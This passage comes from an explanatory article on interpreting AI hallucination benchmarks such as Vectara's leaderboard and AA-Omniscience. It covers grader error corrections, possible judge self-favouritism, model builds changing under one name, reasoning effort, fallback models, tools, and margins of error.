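We can also use the floor to check claims about specificity. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate on Vectara's new leaderboard is 3.3%, so HHEM wrongly flagged at most about 3.4% of its faithful summaries. HHEM's specificity for that model is therefore at least about 96.6%.

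Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 8.75%, this gives 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the grader is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. If they add up to exactly 100%, the observed rate is the same whatever the true rate is, so it can't be used to estimate the true rate.

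In practice, the correction is unreliable when the grader is only slightly better than chance. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* is 51.4%, which makes the denominator less than 0.03. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would therefore become an error of about 36 points in the corrected rate.

Even with a good grader, a small error in the specificity estimate can change the corrected rate substantially when hallucinations are rare. An observed rate of 6.5% corresponds to a true rate of 2% if specificity is 95%, but 0.7% if it is 94% and 3.3% if it is 96%. The grader's error rates also have to be measured on texts similar to those being graded. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy was 76.6% on summaries by models from before ChatGPT but 64.4% on RAGTruth, so a correction based on one set could be badly wrong for the other.

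#### When the grader's errors differ between models

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the correction changes the gaps between models but not their order. The correction can fail completely when the grader's error rates differ between models. For example, if model A copies phrases from the source and model B rewrites everything in its own words, a grader that sometimes mistakes rewriting for hallucination is more likely to wrongly flag model B's answers.

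| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 5% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98% | 92% |
| Observed rate | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Rate after correction with 95% specificity | 1.2% | 6.9% |

Model B is more faithful than model A, but its observed hallucination rate is much higher. Correcting both rates with the average specificity makes the comparison worse, because B then appears to hallucinate almost six times as often as A.

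There is evidence that real graders make uneven errors. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models than people had labelled as unwanted hallucinations, so it was more lenient to those models than to some others. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic measures of factuality on 11 datasets covering summaries, question answering and answers from retrieved documents. The measures were inconsistent with one another, often gave wrong estimates of a system's accuracy, and showed biases.

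A leaderboard could deal with this by having people label a random sample of each model's responses and estimating the grader's errors separately for each model. But good models hallucinate rarely. At a true rate of 3%, a sample of 200 summaries would contain about six hallucinations, too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. The sample would still be large enough for a useful estimate of specificity, which affects the measured rate more when hallucinations are rare.

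### A new grader for AA-Omniscience

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the grader for AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort. The company chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement, but the announcement doesn't give the level of agreement for either grader. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can apply the correction above.

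The firm described the effect on scores as small because most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. That shows little about hallucination rates, because they currently have a 5% weight in the Index, so even a change of 19 percentage points would move it by less than one point. The August update also changed the graders for two other tests and the tasks in a third, so the Index figures don't isolate the effect of the change to AA-Omniscience.

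A modest disagreement between graders could change the hallucination rate substantially. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 22 out of the 32 it did not answer correctly, or 69%. If a new grader labels three of the wrong answers partially correct, perhaps because they are right apart from rounding, the rate falls to 19 out of 32, or 59%, while accuracy remains at 68%. On the current weights, the Index would rise by about half a point.

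Such a change may not have happened, but Artificial Analysis' statement doesn't rule it out. Differences between AA-Omniscience rates from before and after 6 August could therefore come from the grader as well as the models. The firm recalculated the scores on its own site, but articles and tables on other sites still show the older figures.

### Graders that judge their own developer's models

After the change, an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models against their competitors, just as a Google model had previously graded Google's. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Vectara calls this an "echo chamber" effect, and in its 2024 account of HHEM-2.0 it states that language models have an advantage when judging their own output. It gives no measurements to support this, and it was promoting an alternative to such judges. Vectara is in a similar position, since HHEM has graded the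 company's own Mockingbird model.

The FaithJudge paper tested for this bias by using three models as judges and comparing the rankings they produced. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in responses by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini first, with 29 hallucinations to its own 31. The OpenAI and Google judges therefore each ranked the other's responses above their own, which is the opposite of what favouritism would produce. But three judges are too few to show that language models in general don't favour themselves, and a slight bias could still affect the order of closely matched models.

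Some benchmarks use several judges as a precaution. Google DeepMind's grounding test has used one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses panels with one model from each of the same three companies to reduce judges' bias toward models from their own family. Each verdict still comes from only one judge on the panel, so the panel spreads any bias across developers, but the other judges can't overrule a biased verdict.

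AA-Omniscience has a single judge, but the risk of favouritism is probably smaller there because comparing a short response with a reference answer leaves less room for preference than rating the quality of a report. The August results also show no obvious favouritism, as Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, gained the most on the Index. Artificial Analysis could test for it directly by having Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.6 Luna grade the same stored answers. If the switch to Luna lowered hallucination rates more for OpenAI's models than for Google's, people could check the answers on which the graders disagreed and decide which grader was biased.

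## Checking the evaluation date and the model configuration

Two scores under one model name can come from different models. DeepSeek offers its V4.1 Flash model to programmers under the name "deepseek-flash". On 17 October 2026, it replaced the September build with a new one under the same name, so software that called "deepseek-flash" began receiving answers from a different model. Two tests of the same build can also use different reasoning effort, tools or fallback models.

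### Five dates behind one score

Five dates matter for any published score: when the developer released the build, when the testers ran it, when the dataset version came into use, when the grader came into use, and when someone read the figure (the snapshot date). Here are the dates for an 84% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis published for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash.

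| Date | For the 84% score |
|---|---|
| Model build | 31 July 2026 |
| Test run | On or shortly before 31 July 2026 |
| Dataset version | AA-Omniscience v1, from November 2025 |
| Grader | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in use until 6 August 2026 |
| Snapshot | 31 July 2026 |

The figure went out of date quickly. The grader changed within a week, DeepSeek withdrew the model in September, and the dataset changed in October.

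A recent "last updated" date on a leaderboard shows only that something on it has changed, perhaps a price or a row for a new model. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420*, a page about the model's April build, has a notice that the firm still benchmarks this older build's "performance", but every 18 hours instead of every 6. "Performance" here almost certainly means speed. The listed cost of running the quality tests can also change without a new run, because Artificial Analysis calculates it from the evaluation's token counts and live measurements of how often the provider can reuse stored input. The hallucination rate on such a page can therefore be months old even if the speed next to it was measured hours ago.

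A score can also change without a new run, because testers who keep a model's answers can grade them again. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt v2, a physics test, after the test's creators improved the grading. A new date on that leaderboard could therefore reflect new grading rather than a new run.

The snapshot date matters because leaderboards sometimes contain mistakes. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, the lowest of any model. When the benchmark launched, the same model had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of nearly 50%. At the same accuracy, a 0% rate would have given it a net score of 36, higher than the top score of 33 on the April leaderboard. By April, Claude 4.1 Opus was no longer among the models with the lowest rates. The 0% was probably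 a missing value or a failed run, but anyone who copied it in March could still be quoting it.

### New builds under an old name

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows how often the model behind a name can change. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the company assigned the name "deepseek-chat" to eleven successive builds, from a version of V2 to V4 Flash. The name "deepseek-v4-flash" first referred to the April 2026 build, then to the July build, and from September to a different model, V4.1 Flash, which has almost twice as many parameters.

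DeepSeek announced these changes, but customers who didn't read the log would have had no warning, because they still called the model the same way. Tests of successive builds show that the differences can be large.

| Name | Builds compared | Test | Earlier build | Later build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-reasoner | R1, January and May 2025 | Hallucination rate on Vectara's old articles | 14.3% | 7.7% |
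| deepseek-v4-flash | V4 Flash, April and July 2026 | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1 | 96% | 84% |
| deepseek-flash | V4.1 Flash, September and October 2026 | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8% | 42.6% |

DeepSeek claimed in May 2025 that the new R1 hallucinated much less, and Vectara's figures support this. DeepSeek itself reported the accuracy figures for V4.1 Flash, which come from a set of difficult academic questions and don't measure how often either build hallucinates.

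In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Flash nearly always attempted questions it could not answer correctly. For the July build, DeepSeek kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Artificial Analysis (2026) then found the same accuracy, 37%, but a lower hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, the April build gave about 60 wrong answers and the July build about 53. The July build more often abstained or gave a partial answer where the April build would have been wrong.

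Announcements can also be wrong about which model a name will call. When it launched V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September all requests for the larger V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash. After users objected, the company kept V4 Pro available. Someone who tested "deepseek-v4-pro" in late September and had read only the launch announcement would have wrongly attributed the results to V4.1 Flash.

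#### Separating a new build from a new dataset

The October build of V4.1 Flash arrived in the same month as version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. A difference between the model's September and November scores could therefore come from the build, the questions or both. The grader is a less likely cause because Artificial Analysis used GPT-5.6 Luna for both versions.

Separating the effect of a new build from the effect of new questions takes at least three results. Suppose the September build had a hallucination rate of 90% on version 1 of the benchmark, and the October build had 70% on version 1 and 66% on version 1.1. The new build would account for 20 points of the fall and the new questions for 4. Without the October build's result on version 1, a reader would see only a fall of 24 points. Running the September build on version 1.1 would show whether the new questions affect both builds equally.

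Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives V4.1 Flash a net score of −5 but no build date. The comparison still includes SciCode, a coding test that the firm dropped from its Intelligence Index in October, so the score probably belongs to the September build. The net score alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate, which would be 67% if the model's accuracy is 37% but 94% if its accuracy is 46%.

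People can still test the September build because DeepSeek published its weights, or parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, lists both builds and notes that only the weights differ. It also makes the October build the default, so people who run the model on their own computers also need to record which build they used. With a closed model, outsiders can't repeat an old test once the developer withdraws the build.

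### Gemini 3 Pro's changing score

Gemini 3 Pro's results on version 1 of AA-Omniscience changed while the model's name stayed the same. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% at the model's launch in November 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* later reported 54% and 88%. The version 1 leaderboard used for the comparison with Vectara's rates showed 56% and 91%.

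The number of wrong answers barely changed, although the hallucination rate rose from 88% to 91%. At launch, the model did not answer 47 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 41. Later, it did not answer 44 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 91% of those, or about 40. The rate rose because the model gave more correct answers and fewer abstentions or partial answers, so the increase alone does not show that the model became less reliable.

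The rise in correct answers is harder to explain. Artificial Analysis used three graders for version 1. It started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview between January and June 2026 because the older model had been deprecated. It switched again in August, to GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna can't have caused the rise, because accuracy had already reached 56% in March. The earlier change of grader could have caused it, and so could revised questions or a new run of the tested model. Google may even have changed the tested model, which it had released as a preview. If Artificial Analysis still has the answers from November 2025, grading them with all three graders would show how much of the rise came from grading.

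### How a rank can fall when the score does not

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in March 2026, at 56%. In the April copy it still had 56% but was third, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. That model took the top two places, with 57% at extra-high effort and 56% at high effort.

Such drops in rank are larger on leaderboards that list each effort setting separately. If Artificial Analysis had counted GPT-5.5 once, Gemini 3 Pro would have dropped one place instead of two. By early September, Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5.1 first and second, at different effort settings, and the older Fable 5 third. All three were at least 65% accurate, so a model with 56% accuracy could no longer rank near the top.

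The same thing happened with hallucination rates. In April, the lowest rate was 17%, for an entry of xAI's Grok 4.20 labeled "0309 v2". Another entry for the model, labeled "0309", had a rate of 22%. The labels suggest two builds but don't show what changed between them. By early September, neither entry was in the top three, where rates ranged from 1% to 13%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate.

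A claim such as "the least hallucinating model" therefore needs a date, because the ranking can change when better models arrive. It should preferably include the score as well, since a score of 17% still means the same thing later if the questions, grader and formula stay the same.

### Reference answers that go out of date

Reference answers can become wrong when the world changes. Suppose a question set from January 2025 asked, "Which DeepSeek model does the name deepseek-chat call?" The reference answer would be V3. By December 2025 the correct answer was V3.2, and DeepSeek planned to discontinue the name in July 2026, which would leave the question with no good answer. If the testers never updated the set, they would mark "V3.2" wrong and give the point to an older model that answered "V3".

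This is the reverse of the problem with the Tokyo Olympics answer, where the model's information was older than the reference answer. In both cases the score depends on when the testers ran the model.

Even a few outdated reference answers can matter for a model that is rarely wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 1 wrongly, and abstains on 49. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 1 out of 50, or 2%. If one of its correct answers is marked wrong because the reference answer is outdated, the rate almost doubles to 2 out of 51, or about 4%. One more wrong answer would barely change the rate for a model that already had 22 per 100 questions.

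The simplest way to keep a question's correct answer from changing is to put a date in the question. "Which model did deepseek-chat call on 1 January 2025?" will always have the same answer. The AA-Omniscience question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020 works the same way. Benchmark designers can also leave out facts that are likely to change, such as current office-holders and the latest version of a program, but then the test won't show whether a model's knowledge is current.

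Another approach is to revise the questions regularly, as Artificial Analysis does. Faithfulness tests mostly avoid the problem because the supplied document does not change. A summary of a 2024 article can be faithful to it in 2026 even if the article is out of date.

### Reasoning effort

A controlled study of reasoning effort would change only the effort and keep the build, questions, prompt and grader the same. It would also repeat each run to measure how much the results vary by chance. Artificial Analysis comes close when it tests several settings of a model, but it runs AA-Omniscience only once per setting.

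At the highest settings, extra effort seems to add little knowledge. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% at max effort and 67% at extra-high effort. The gap was also about one point on version 1, as it was for GPT-5.5 between extra-high and high effort. This makes sense because the test provides no documents or search. Working through a question first may help a model recall a fact more reliably, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

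The effort setting can affect whether a model answers at all more than it affects accuracy. At extra-high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 had 66% accuracy and a net score of no more than 46, so it gave at least about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. At max effort, its accuracy was no higher but its net score was 48, so it gave at most about 18. These figures imply a hallucination rate of at least 59% at extra-high effort and at most 53% at max, although rounding could make the real gap smaller.

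GPT-6 Astra does not follow this pattern. In early September it had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort. A one-point difference between single runs is too small to show that more effort made the model worse, but there is no sign that the extra effort helped. But on Vectara's old articles, GPT-5's hallucination rate was much lower at high effort than at minimal effort. More reasoning may help more when the model can check its work against a document.

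These results come from a few models, and the AA-Omniscience comparisons cover only neighbouring settings at the top of the range, so they don't establish a general rule that reasoning raises or lowers hallucination rates. For a particular model, the useful score is the one at the setting the reader will use. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are hard to apply because the company reported the best result at any effort for each test, and those results may have come from different settings.

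Temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, can also change answers. At 0, a model nearly always chooses the most likely word. At higher temperatures, a model that gives two dates similar probabilities may answer with one on the first run and the other on the second. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for models that do not reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value.

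### Fallback models

A score can include answers from two models. Artificial Analysis labelled its test of Claude Fable 5 "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which means that Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, could answer when Fable 5 declined. The label for Fable 5.1 is "Default Fallback", which doesn't name the second model. If Anthropic changed the default, a later test with the same label could use a different second model.

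The labels don't show how often the fallback answered, but even a small share of fallback answers could change the hallucination rate substantially. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 gave about 68 correct and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a hallucination rate of 69%. Suppose the fallback supplied 4 of those answers, 2 correct and 2 wrong. Without it, those 4 questions would count as abstentions, leaving 66 correct and 20 wrong answers. The hallucination rate would fall to 20 out of 34, or 59%, but the net score would still be 46.

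Whether to include the fallback's answers in the score depends on what the reader wants to know. Customers who use Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched on receive answers from both models, so the combined score describes their experience better. A researcher who wants to know whether training made Fable 5.1 more willing to abstain needs the results without the fallback. Publishing the share of answers that came from the fallback, and how many of those were wrong, would serve both.

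### Web search and other tools

Giving a model tools can change its score far more than updating it to a new build. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek reported an accuracy of 36.8% for the September build of V4.1 Flash without tools and 63.9% with them. For V4 Pro, the August results were 42.7% and 60.0%. V4 Pro was almost 6 points ahead without tools but almost 4 points behind with them, so someone choosing between the two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which scores they used, even though both sets are correct.

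DeepSeek did not specify in its change log which tools the models had, so web search may not account for all of the gain. The figures also measure accuracy, which can rise without the hallucination rate falling. A model with search may find a wrong answer on an unreliable website and repeat it with more confidence. To test the effect of search, evaluators need to report wrong answers and abstentions separately, with and without the tool, on the same questions.

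"With web search" can also describe several configurations. In November 2026, DeepSeek began offering programmers two forms of web search. With reasoning off, the model searches as needed and answers with citations. With reasoning on, it can search and read pages over several steps, which gives it more chances to correct a bad result but also more pages to misread.

Chatbots differ in the same way from the models that leaderboards test. DeepSeek's app combines the model with web search, file reading and safety checks. AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so a correct answer from the app to one of the benchmark's questions does not show that the leaderboard is wrong.

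## Reconciling one model's conflicting scores, with margins of error

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra less than a week apart, and one rate was twelve times the other. Here are the two figures, with the details needed for the earlier checks.

| | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% (2% for part of launch day) | 51% |
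| Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% (9.4% for part of launch day) | 92% |
| Property | Unclear | Factual correctness |
| Items | Number not published | 6,000 short questions |
| Formula | Unclear | Wrong answers among all non-correct responses |
| Dataset version | Unclear | AA-Omniscience v1 |
| Grader | Unclear | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Configuration | Best result at any effort | Max effort, no tools |
| Published | 3 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |

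The first column has many gaps because OpenAI's system card describes the test only briefly. Even the first check, on which property the test measures, requires guesswork. OpenAI's earlier research post on hallucination dealt with false answers to factual questions, so the 4.2% may well concern factual correctness too.

In the same post, OpenAI divided wrong answers by all questions. If it did that again for Astra, the formula explains part of the gap. Artificial Analysis' 51% covers only the questions that Astra did not answer correctly, so converting it to a share of all questions requires the model's accuracy. On the version 1 leaderboard, Astra at high effort ranked first with a net score of 44, and the third-place model scored 43. Astra at max effort was not in the top three, so its net score was at most about 43. Combined with a 51% hallucination rate, that limits its accuracy to about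 62%, which leaves at least 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. Dividing by all questions therefore narrows the gap from 51 versus 4.2 to about 19 or more versus 4.2.

The remaining gap is more than fourfold. Artificial Analysis chose specialised questions and allowed no web search, while OpenAI may have used easier questions or given the model tools. Without a description of OpenAI's test, nobody outside the company can say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

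Both publishers found that Astra hallucinates less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured a fall by a factor of about three, from 12.2% to 4.2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51%, with no loss of accuracy. If GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62% of questions correctly, as Astra did, it gave about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, against Astra's 19. Each publisher presumably tested both models in the same way, so comparing the two models within one publisher's results is much safer than comparing the two publishers' figures for Astra.

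Neither hallucination rate should be assumed to hold for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores on reasoning tests, lists GPT-6.2 under the date 17 November 2026.

### A model with scores on several benchmarks

Gemini 3 Pro is better suited to a full reconciliation because its publishers gave more detail and all the scores below date from November and December 2025.

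| Test | Score | Property | Item | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, new articles | 13.6% | Faithfulness | Article to summarise | Flagged summaries |
| FACTS, grounding part | 69.0% | Faithfulness | Request about a document | Passing answers |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | 88% | Factual correctness | Specialised question | Wrong answers among non-correct responses |
| SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | Factual correctness | Short question | Correct answers |
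| FACTS, parametric part | 76.4% | Factual correctness | Trivia-style question | Correct answers |

The last three tests measure the same property, and a reader can convert their scores to the share of questions the model did not answer correctly. That share was 47% on AA-Omniscience, 28% on SimpleQA Verified and 24% on the parametric part of FACTS. The conversion removes the 88% figure, because most of its difference from the other scores came from the formula.

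Differences in the questions probably explain most of the remaining gap between the scores. Google DeepMind describes the parametric questions in FACTS as "trivia style", whereas AA-Omniscience includes questions about topics such as the heating value of coal coke, so a model is unlikely to do equally well on both.

The SimpleQA Verified abstract reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. F1 is close to plain accuracy for a model that nearly always answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 55.6 in the abstract and a score of 54.5% in Google's later announcement, which are consistent if the second is an accuracy and the model abstained on about 4% of questions. F1 is noticeably higher than accuracy for a model that often abstains. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the original SimpleQA correctly, but its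 F1 score would be about 30. Comparing a cautious model's F1 score with another model's accuracy would therefore favor the cautious model.

Gemini 3 Pro's AA-Omniscience rate converts to about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Vectara flags about 14 of every 100 summaries the model writes. The first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole summaries, so together they don't show that the model is three times as reliable with a document as without one. Artificial Analysis also picked its questions partly for their difficulty, so a different set could have produced 20 wrong answers or 60. A researcher could measure how much a document helps by asking the model the same questions with and without one that contains the answers.

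Gemini 3 Pro failed about 14% of items on Vectara's test and 31% on the grounding part of FACTS, although both measure faithfulness. The two tests use different documents, tasks and graders. Having the FACTS judges grade Vectara's summaries would show how much of the gap comes from the grader, but no one has done this, and the gap remains unexplained.

### The standard error of a score

A test uses a limited number of items, and another set of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a percentage, it is

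standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score written as a fraction and n is the number of items. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items from the same pool, about 95% of the ranges calculated in this way would include the score for the whole pool.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13.6% on Vectara's 7,731 articles has a standard error of √(0.136 × 0.864/7,731), or 0.0039, which gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Its 72.1% on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified has a margin of 2.8 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many items.

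For an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, n is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Astra's 51% is a share of roughly 2,280 of the 6,000 questions in version 1, so its margin is about 2 points. Version 1.1 has half as many questions, so the same result would have a margin of about 3 points. The rate also becomes less precise as models answer more questions correctly. If a model answered 95% of the 3,000 questions correctly, n would be only 150, and a hallucination rate of 50% would have a margin of 8 points.

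Comparing two models requires the margin of error for the difference between their scores. If the scores are independent, that margin is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is unusual in publishing a margin for each part of the test, which makes the calculation easy. The last column of this table and the entire margin in the bottom row come from that calculation.

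| Part of FACTS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Difference | Margin of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Multimodal | 46.9 ± 3.6 | 44.1 ± 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Parametric | 63.2 ± 2.0 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Search | 63.9 ± 2.0 | 77.7 ± 1.6 | −13.8 | 2.6 |
| Overall | 62.1 | 61.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second on FACTS and GPT-5 third, but the gap between their overall scores is far too small to support that order. The scores are almost equal only because the models' clear differences on three of the four parts cancel out. Of those three, GPT-5 is much better at the one with web search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at the other two.

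Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on grounding, about 5 points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gained 13 points on the parametric questions. Both changes exceed the margin of error of about 3 points. So the newer model answered more questions correctly from memory but was less faithful to a supplied document, which fits its poor result on Vectara's leaderboard.

Net scores need a slightly different formula, because each question contributes 1, 0 or −1. The standard error is √((c + w − s²)/n), where c and w are the fractions of correct and wrong answers and s is the net score, c − w. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, this gives margins of about 2 points for the leading models. Astra's one-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 put it in first place, but was too small to show that it was the better model.

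On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Fable 5.1. The margins of error on these scores are between 2 and 3 points. Carbon's 6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is larger than the margin of about 3.5 points for that difference. The 2-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is well within its margin of about 4 points.

### Comparing models on the same questions

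Those calculations treat the two models' scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both models answer the same questions, so much of the uncertainty is shared. An unusually hard set lowers both scores but changes the gap between them little. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the questions on which the models got different results.

If, out of n questions, model A alone is correct on b and model B alone is correct on c, the difference in their accuracy is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n. Questions that both models or neither answered correctly count only toward n.

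Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on version 1.1 was 68% at max effort and 67% at extra-high effort, a gap of about 30 of the 3,000 questions. That gap is within the unpaired margin of 2.4 points, but the paired margin could be smaller because the two settings belong to one model and may agree on nearly every question. If the model answered 90 questions correctly only at max effort and 60 only at extra-high, the paired margin would be 0.8 points, and the one-point gap would be distinguishable from chance. If the split were 315 to 285, the paired margin would be 1.6 points, and the same gap would not be distinguishable from chance. A reader can't work out the actual paired margin without the results for each question.

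Pairing is harder for the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate because two models' rates have different denominators. One solution is to compare wrong answers as a share of all questions. Another is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new sets from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates both models' rates on each set. The spread of the differences between the two rates gives the margin of error. Each draw must keep both models' answers to a question together, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

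A paired comparison on Vectara's leaderboard should include only the articles that both models summarised. If the excluded articles are the hard ones, the result applies only to the easier articles that remain.

### Related items and repeated runs

The simple formula assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Vectara's "articles" are segments of text, and one of its published examples comes from a processor manual. If the set contained ten segments of that manual, a model that misunderstood the processor might fail on several of them, so the ten summaries would provide less information about its hallucination rate than ten on unrelated subjects.

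Statisticians call such groups clusters. With equal clusters of m items, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If Vectara's articles came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 2.8, and Gemini 3 Pro's margin would rise from 0.8 to about 1.3 points. This is only an illustration, because the real grouping is unknown. AA-Omniscience could have clusters too, if its question-writing agent drew several questions from one publication. HalluHard certainly has them, because an error early in a conversation can affect later answers.

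A benchmark can also have many summaries in total but few per model. The 660 labelled summaries in *FaithBench* cover only 66 articles, so each model's rate comes from at most 66 summaries. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the order of neighbouring models in its ranking could easily be due to chance.

Averaging repeated runs reduces a different kind of uncertainty, which arises because a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model has 62% accuracy on 3,000 questions, with a 50% chance of answering correctly on a fifth of them and the same result every time on the rest. Averaging five runs instead of using one would reduce its margin of error only from 1.7 percentage points to 1.6.

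Repeated runs help more when the gap between models or settings is small. Two runs of the model just described, on the same questions, would usually differ by less than 1.1 points, but a difference of half a point would be common. One-point gaps on AA-Omniscience are hard to interpret with only one run per setting. Artificial Analysis gives models five attempts at each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, a test on long documents. Treating these as 500 independent results would give a margin of 4.4 points for a score of 50%. If a model nearly always succeeds or fails on the same tasks, the true margin is closer to 10 points, because there are still only 100 tasks.

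OpenAI partly attributed the changes to Astra's hallucination rate to run-to-run variation, and the published numbers allow a rough check. The rates Forlini recorded for the two models, 4.2%, 2%, 12.2% and 9.4%, correspond to 21, 10, 61 and 47 answers out of 500. This may be a coincidence, since four percentages with one decimal place would all fit 500 items by chance about one time in sixteen. If the test did have 500 items, Astra's rate changed by only 11 answers, and its 4.2% rate had a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points.

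A new run is still unlikely to explain the whole episode. Both models' rates fell together and later returned to exactly their original values, which a new run would rarely reproduce. OpenAI more likely switched between two sets of results it already had, perhaps from different graders or checkpoints.

OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, which tends to make a model look slightly better than it is because each result is noisy. If five settings had the same true hallucination rate of 5.2%, and each took a separate test of 500 items, the lowest of the five results would average about 4%. Using the same items for all five would reduce this bias but not remove it.

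### Errors that a margin does not cover

A margin of error shows how far a score might move if the model were tested on other items from the same pool and graded the same way. It doesn't account for the grader's systematic errors. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of faithful summaries, testing a million articles would narrow the margin of error but leave those false flags in the score.

Grader error can matter more than sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro's measured hallucination rate of 13.6% has a sampling range from about 12.8% to 14.4%. If HHEM catches 80% of hallucinations and passes 95% of faithful summaries, the corrected rate is 11.5%. If it passes 98% of faithful summaries instead, the corrected rate is 14.9%. Uncertainty about this one property of the grader produces a range about twice as wide as the sampling range.

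The margin of error also doesn't account for the choice of dataset. On the three tests of factual correctness, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, 72.1% and 76.4%, with margins of 1.3, 2.8 and 1.8 points. Each score may be a good estimate for its own pool of questions, but none of the margins reflects the 20 points by which another pool would move the score. For someone who wants to use the model for tax law or veterinary medicine, the choice of pool is by far the larger source of uncertainty, and adding questions from the same pool would not reduce it.

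### Deciding what a gap means

If two tests measure different properties or count different units, such as single answers and whole summaries, the gap between their scores is a difference of definition. Margins of error don't apply to such a gap, and it is no reason to think either score is wrong. If only the scoring formulas differ, the reader can convert both scores to wrong answers per 100 questions and then judge any gap that remains.

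If the definitions match but the dataset version, grader or model build changed between the tests, the difference in scores is a change over time. That difference is evidence about the model only if the questions and the grader stayed the same.

A gap between two models' scores can count as a real difference when both were tested on the same version of the benchmark, with the same grader, and under settings a user might choose between. The gap should also exceed the margin of error for the difference, preferably calculated from a paired comparison, and be too large for uneven grading to explain. Vectara's detector may penalize one model's style more than another's, so a cautious reader of its leaderboard would want a gap of several points, even though the sampling margin is below one point.

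Some gaps can't be placed in any of these categories because the publisher has left out too much information. Calling them unexplained is better than picking the most likely cause.

| Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
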